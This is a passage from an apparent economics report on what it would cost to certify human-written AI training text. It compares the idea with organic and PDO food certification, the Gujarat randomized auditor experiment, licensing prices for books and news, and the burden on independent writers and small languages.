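|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $285 | $325 | 2.9% |
| $100,000 | $627 | $850 | 0.6% |
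| $1 million | $3,624 | $3,250 | 0.4% |
| $10 million | $15,023 | $8,375 | 0.15% |

CCOF charges extra for the inspection, at $90 an hour for the inspector's work and $50 an hour for travel. USDA estimates that a full annual inspection takes about ten hours, so with four hours of driving it would cost $1,100. A farm with $10,000 of organic sales would then spend 14% of that on certification, and one with $1 million would spend 0.5%. Small farms with tidy records probably need less than ten hours, but they would still spend a much larger share of their sales than large farms.

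The U.S. federal government refunds 75% of a farm's certification costs, up to $750 for each type of activity, such as crops or livestock. The Ohio certifier OEFFA lists a 2026 fee of $1,195 for the smallest farms, or $400 after the refund, in its *Fees and Deadlines*. Kentucky's state certifier charges $500, with no extra fee for the inspection, according to OAK's *How to Choose a Certifier*, a guide for farmers.

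ATTRA's *Organic Certification Cost Share Program Funded in Budget Reconciliation* puts the refund budget at $8 million a year through 2031, enough for about 10,700 payments of $750 in a country with almost 29,000 certified operations. The National Organic Coalition's *Persistence Is Powerful* (2026) reports that USDA took nearly a year to release the 2025 funds and pays applicants in the order they apply until the money runs out. CCOF's *Incoming 2026 Certification Fee Changes* (2025) announced a 3.6% fee increase and a policy of small annual increases.

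Producers of protected foods pay for their inspections too. The certifier Kiwa charges dairy farms that supply Squacquerone di Romagna, a soft Italian PDO cheese, €300 to join and up to €0.80 per hectolitre of milk. If the milk sells for about €50 a hectolitre, the variable fee is at most 1.6% of its value. Farms also pay a fixed yearly charge, which takes a larger share of income from those with small herds.

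### What the 2023 rule costs everyone

USDA estimated that the 2023 rule would cost $19.3 million a year and bring benefits of $32.9 million a year, averaged over 15 years at a 3% discount rate. At a 7% rate, the figures are $14.4 million and $24.3 million. The largest cost, $8.3 million a year, is certifying the American traders and brokers who had been exempt. The extra inspection work for American certifiers costs less than $100,000.

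USDA estimated the rule's benefits by assuming a 2% fraud rate that the rule would halve. It then cut the estimated saving in half, because some honest businesses unknowingly gain from fraud elsewhere in the supply chain and nobody can predict how prices would respond. That left a benefit of $27 million in the first year, which grows with the organic market. If the other assumptions hold, the rule pays for itself when the true fraud rate is above about 1.2%. Known cases in US grain alone suggest a higher rate in that market, so the rule was probably worth its cost.

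### Does paperwork drive small farms out?

Many organic farmers think the paperwork of certification is a burden, but the direct evidence is weak. Carter, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Appraising the administrative burden of USDA organic certification*, read a random sample of 538 from 5,403 letters in which certifiers told American producers they had broken a rule. About 73% concerned administration, such as late renewals, unpaid fees or missing records, and 29% concerned farming, processing or labelling. Some letters raised both, and 13% concerned the farm's plan, which is partly administrative. Fewer than 8% involved substances or ingredients that the rules forbid or restrict.

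Carter and colleagues cite earlier research in which fees and paperwork led small farms to give up certification or never apply. The letters they obtained do not give farm size, so they cannot show whether small farms struggled most. Most of the letters came from 2015, although the request covered three years, and the set may be incomplete. Inspectors often discover a forbidden spray by reading the records, so a high share of paperwork violations is not necessarily a fault.

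The lesson for data suppliers is to automate record-keeping where possible. Freelance writers will soon stop filling in a form for every article, but an editing program can save their drafts without any effort from them.

### Who the certifier works for

A certifier that refuses a client loses that client's fees. Under CCOF's rates, a farm with $10 million in sales pays as much each year as 52 of the smallest farms, so refusing a large seller, which could do the most damage, also costs the certifier the most. Clients can also switch certifiers, and CCOF waives its $350 application fee for those that transfer to it. This is normal competition, but it makes it easier to look for a more lenient inspector.

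Fees can also discourage the most useful checks. Oregon Tilth does not charge for unannounced inspections, which is fair to honest farms. But a five-hour surprise visit costs the certifier $360 at its own hourly rate, so Oregon Tilth has no financial reason to make more than the required 5%.

Certifiers also have reasons to be strict. Many are non-profits that farmers founded to protect the organic label, and USDA can suspend careless ones. It is hard to say how much the conflict of interest matters in organic food, because nobody has randomly assigned certifiers to farms and compared the results, as economists have done with pollution audits in India.

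### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, and a favourable report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the measurements. This happened even though an auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed new approval every two years, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

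Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 in the new system for two years. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
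- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the report said. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose figures best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

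Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution limit, and a suspicious number fell just below it. Under the new system, in which a central fund paid the auditors, false passes were 80% less common. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the central fund paid them, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted better auditors.

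Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a higher fee alone would leave room for bribes, and repeat measurements would do little if lenient auditors still won more customers. They also warn that the result may not carry over to other industries. Still, Gujarat's old rules on rotation and licences had not prevented widespread false reporting, so a data scheme should not rely on such rules alone. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

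### What accreditors add

An accreditor audits certifiers and sets rules for how they supervise their staff. Under USDA's 2023 rule, a certifier must watch each inspector at work at least once every three years, or every year if the inspector has less than three years' experience. New inspectors need 40 extra hours of training.

An accreditor can also limit what a certifier may certify. In July 2026 Accredia (2026), Italy's national accreditor, reduced the certifier CEVIQ's approval in the category of protected foods that includes eggs, honey and dairy products. Accredia described the reduction as procedural, so it doesn't necessarily mean that CEVIQ did anything wrong. In *Circolare informativa DC N° 30/2026* (2026), Accredia informed certifiers of a new common policy on protected names, which binds Europe's national accreditors from the same month.

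This oversight improves certifiers' work but doesn't change who pays them. When an accreditor removes a bad certifier, as the authorities did in the Parma ham case, its replacement collects fees from the same producers.

### Keeping a data certifier independent

A data certifier would face pressure from both the supplier and the developer. The supplier wants its text to pass. Before the developer trains on a lot, it may want the certifier to find AI text, because a failed lot justifies a refund. After it has trained a model and told customers that the data came from people, it would prefer that the certifier find none. A certifier that depended on either party would have a reason to bias its results.

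The Gujarat design suggests a way around this. Suppliers and developers could each pay a small levy on every sale into a fund, which would assign certifiers by lottery for a fixed term of perhaps two years and pay them a flat fee high enough to cover the work. A second certifier would repeat 20% of the checks, and certifiers' pay would depend partly on their accuracy. The fund should also bar certifiers from selling other services, such as detection software or consulting, to the companies they inspect.

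Text is easier to recheck than factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because a second certifier can examine exactly the same documents. The fund could also adapt a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that Duflo and colleagues mention, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The fund could hire people to join a supplier as writers and hand in chatbot text, to test whether the supplier or the certifier notices. It would tell both afterwards and remove the text before delivery.

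Two difficulties remain. Gujarat's regulator could order factories to accept an assigned auditor, whereas a voluntary data scheme could do so only if the main developers refused to buy from suppliers outside it. The engineering colleges also had instruments that measured pollution directly, but no instrument measures whether someone composed a paragraph or copied it from a phone, so two certifiers could agree and both be wrong. Planted text would help, since the fund would already know whether it was composed or copied.

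### The price of a trillion words

The cost of human text depends mainly on whether a developer commissions it or finds it already written. A pretraining collection of 15 trillion tokens, near the low end for recent models, holds about 11 trillion words. Commissioning that much text at 10 cents a word would cost $1.1 trillion. Writing it in one year would take 51 million people, each producing 1,000 words a day for 220 days.

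A post-training set of 100 million words is a more ordinary purchase, which would cost $10 million and take about 455 writers a year to produce. Rating data is cheaper per item. Banerjee and colleagues based their figure of $1.30 an example on an earlier project that paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000. That comes to about $1.30 for each of the roughly 45,000 examples in the published dataset, or about $1.55 for each of the roughly 39,000 reported in the project's paper. The $1.30 figure covers only the workers' pay, not recruitment, management or checking.

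Licensing existing work costs less than commissioning it, but the known prices are still far too high to license trillions of words. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 a book for a three-year licence, with half going to the author. That is about 6 cents a word for an 80,000-word book. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, which is roughly $3,000 a book, or nearly 4 cents a word at the same length. The settlement compensates authors for past copying and isn't a licence, but it is one of the few public figures for the value of a large number of books.

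News archives are harder to price. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The agreement covers summaries and excerpts in Amazon's products as well as training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is for training data.

At 4 to 6 cents a word, 11 trillion words would cost $440 billion to $660 billion. A developer with $1 billion to spend on them could pay only about $90 per million words, or less than a hundredth of a cent per word. Human text for pretraining will therefore continue to come mostly from the web, openly licensed collections, and archives whose owners accept very low prices.

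### What inspection would add

The table compares three levels of inspection for the supplier in the earlier example, which has 200 writers who produce 44 million words a year and a price of 10 cents a word. The inspectors' rate of $90 an hour is CCOF's, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Level of checking | Yearly cost | Cost per million words | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of accounts and a sample of 20 writers | $15,600 | $355 | 0.4% |
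| The same, but with every writer checked four times a year | $226,200 | $5,100 | 5% |
| Supervised writing rooms | $1,154,200 | $26,200 | 26% |

Each level includes 80 hours of auditing the supplier's plan, payroll and quantities, and $3,000 for software tests and travel. Checking one writer takes three hours, including a writing session on video. In the supervised rooms, one person earning $40 an hour watches 20 writers, and each desk costs $10 a day. Certifying a post-training set of 100 million words would cost about $35,000 at the first level, $510,000 at the second and $2.6 million at the third.

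The value of this spending depends on how much false text it prevents. If a quarter of the text would be false under signed promises alone, the buyer wastes $25,000 of every $100,000. If the basic inspection cuts the false share to 10%, it saves $15,000 for $355. Supervised rooms cost $26,200 per $100,000 of text, more than the $25,000 they would save even if they removed all the false text. They make sense only where false text does harm beyond the money wasted on it, for instance when it could pass a chatbot's traits to a new model.

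The basic inspection in the table may be too cheap to trust. In Gujarat, an audit price below the cost of taking the measurements was a sign that auditors weren't taking them. If a certifier charges a supplier of this size $2,000 a year, buyers should ask which checks it leaves out.

Checking the dates of an archive costs very little per word. Suppose an inspector spends 40 hours on the archive's database and contracts, and 15 minutes on each of 300 articles to compare its date with the printed edition. That takes 115 hours and costs $10,350, or about $6 per million words for a newspaper archive of 1.8 billion words. If a developer could find 11 trillion words in archives like this, certifying them all would cost about $65 million. The total depends mostly on the number of archives and very little on their size.

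### Do buyers pay more for human work?

FoodNavigator's *Geographical Indications worth a mouth-watering €75 billion* (2020) reports a European Commission study of 3,207 protected names, which found that the products sold for about twice as much on average as similar ones without a protected name. Wine sold for 2.85 times as much, but farm products and foodstuffs for only 1.5 times as much. These ratios overstate what producers gain, because producers spend part of the extra money on the stricter method. The best-known products might also have sold for more than similar ones even without legal protection.

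McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to pay a "human-provenance premium" for verified human labour over similar machine output. They also predict that some human work will become a Veblen good, which people want more as its price rises because the price signals status. They cite evidence that a "handmade" label raises a product's perceived value, and that people rate the same artwork higher when they believe a person made it. They also cite auctions with real money in which bidders offered less for art that they believed involved AI, even if AI had played only a small part.

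These studies provide evidence that people buying for themselves will pay a premium. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented demand that rises with price. They mention Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated work, as a sign that the market is splitting, but Cara provides no evidence of a lasting price difference.

An AI developer has little use for status in its training data. Bidders at the auctions reacted strongly to any AI involvement, but in the experiments on mixed training data, harm grew gradually. A developer should therefore care much less than an art collector about the difference between 0% and 5% AI text.

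The share of human text in a lot suggests a limit to what a certificate is worth to a developer. If an uncertified lot is 24% AI text and a certified one is 5%, a million words from the first contain 760,000 human words and a million from the second contain 950,000. A buyer who cares only about the number of human words would pay up to 25% more for the certified lot. The certificate is worth less where a detector cheaply removes most of the AI text, as it probably does for an ordinary web crawl, and more in post-training, where a supplier can defeat the detector and mistakes do more harm.

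No public evidence shows that developers pay a premium for certified human-made text. In the book and news deals, they pay for permission to use the text, and most of the books predate chatbots, so the prices don't show whether developers would pay more for a certificate. One way to test this would be to offer several developers the same kind of text with and without inspection and compare their bids.

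Sellers of human data also face much stiffer competition than organic farmers do, because generating text with a model costs almost nothing. Banerjee and colleagues found that buying a small amount of human ratings could even make a model worse. One of their three models won 41% of comparisons on summaries before training. After $300 of human data it won 20%, and it needed about $7,800 worth to recover. The other two models had almost no skill at the task to lose. If other buyers have the same experience, they will want human data in large orders or not at all, which would hurt small suppliers.

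Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more optimistic about the long run. In their model, machines keep making work cheaper to produce, but checking it remains expensive because it takes human time. Profits therefore move to whoever can supply verified data, prove where something came from, or insure the buyer against mistakes. This is a theoretical prediction, and it favours certifiers and insurers at least as much as writers.

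### Independent writers and small languages

A novelist whose share from licensing one book is $2,500 cannot easily pay for an inspection. Three hours for a video session and two for reading drafts would cost $450 at CCOF's rate, or 18% of that income. The Authors Guild charges non-members $10 a title, but the fee doesn't cover checking the manuscript.

Writers could share the cost by applying as a group, as small farmers do. Under the sampling rule for organic producer groups, a certifier would inspect at least 32 members of an association of 500. At $450 per inspection, this comes to about $29 a member. Oregon Tilth also charges groups an extra fee equal to the square root of their yearly sales, up to $12,000, so a group with $1 million in sales pays $1,000 more. The association would still need staff to check every member itself each year. It would also have a reason to protect its members.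 One dishonest member could put everyone's certificate at risk.

The premium may not reach the writers. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that platforms could keep it by controlling who gets verified and who is shown to buyers. They add that workers in poorer countries and informal jobs may be the least able to afford a certificate, even when their work depends most on being human. They want these workers to help design the standards.

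Small languages have the same problem on a larger scale, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a certifier spends $50,000 to translate its rules, train an inspector who reads the language, and set a detector's threshold using older texts. That comes to $50 per million words if the language has a billion words to certify, but $5,000 per million if it has 10 million, as much as checking every English writer four times a year. Archives have the same problem. The $10,350 date check costs $6 per million words for a big newspaper and more than $500 per million for a local-language paper with 20 million words. The checks would also be weaker, since detectors miss more AI text outside English.

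If each supplier pays for its own certification, certified data will come mostly from large English-language companies. A levy on sales could spread the cost. A 1% levy on a $10 million English order would raise $100,000, enough to set up certification in two more languages. Developers that sell their models worldwide have some reason to accept the levy, because a model trained on poor text in a language will serve its speakers badly.

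Governments could pay instead. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking systems and verified data are public goods that private companies will underfund. Refunds to organic farmers show that public support can work, but also that depending on it is risky. A farm can usually carry on while it waits a year for $750, but a publisher of schoolbooks in a language with few speakers might not be able to pay for the inspection upfront.
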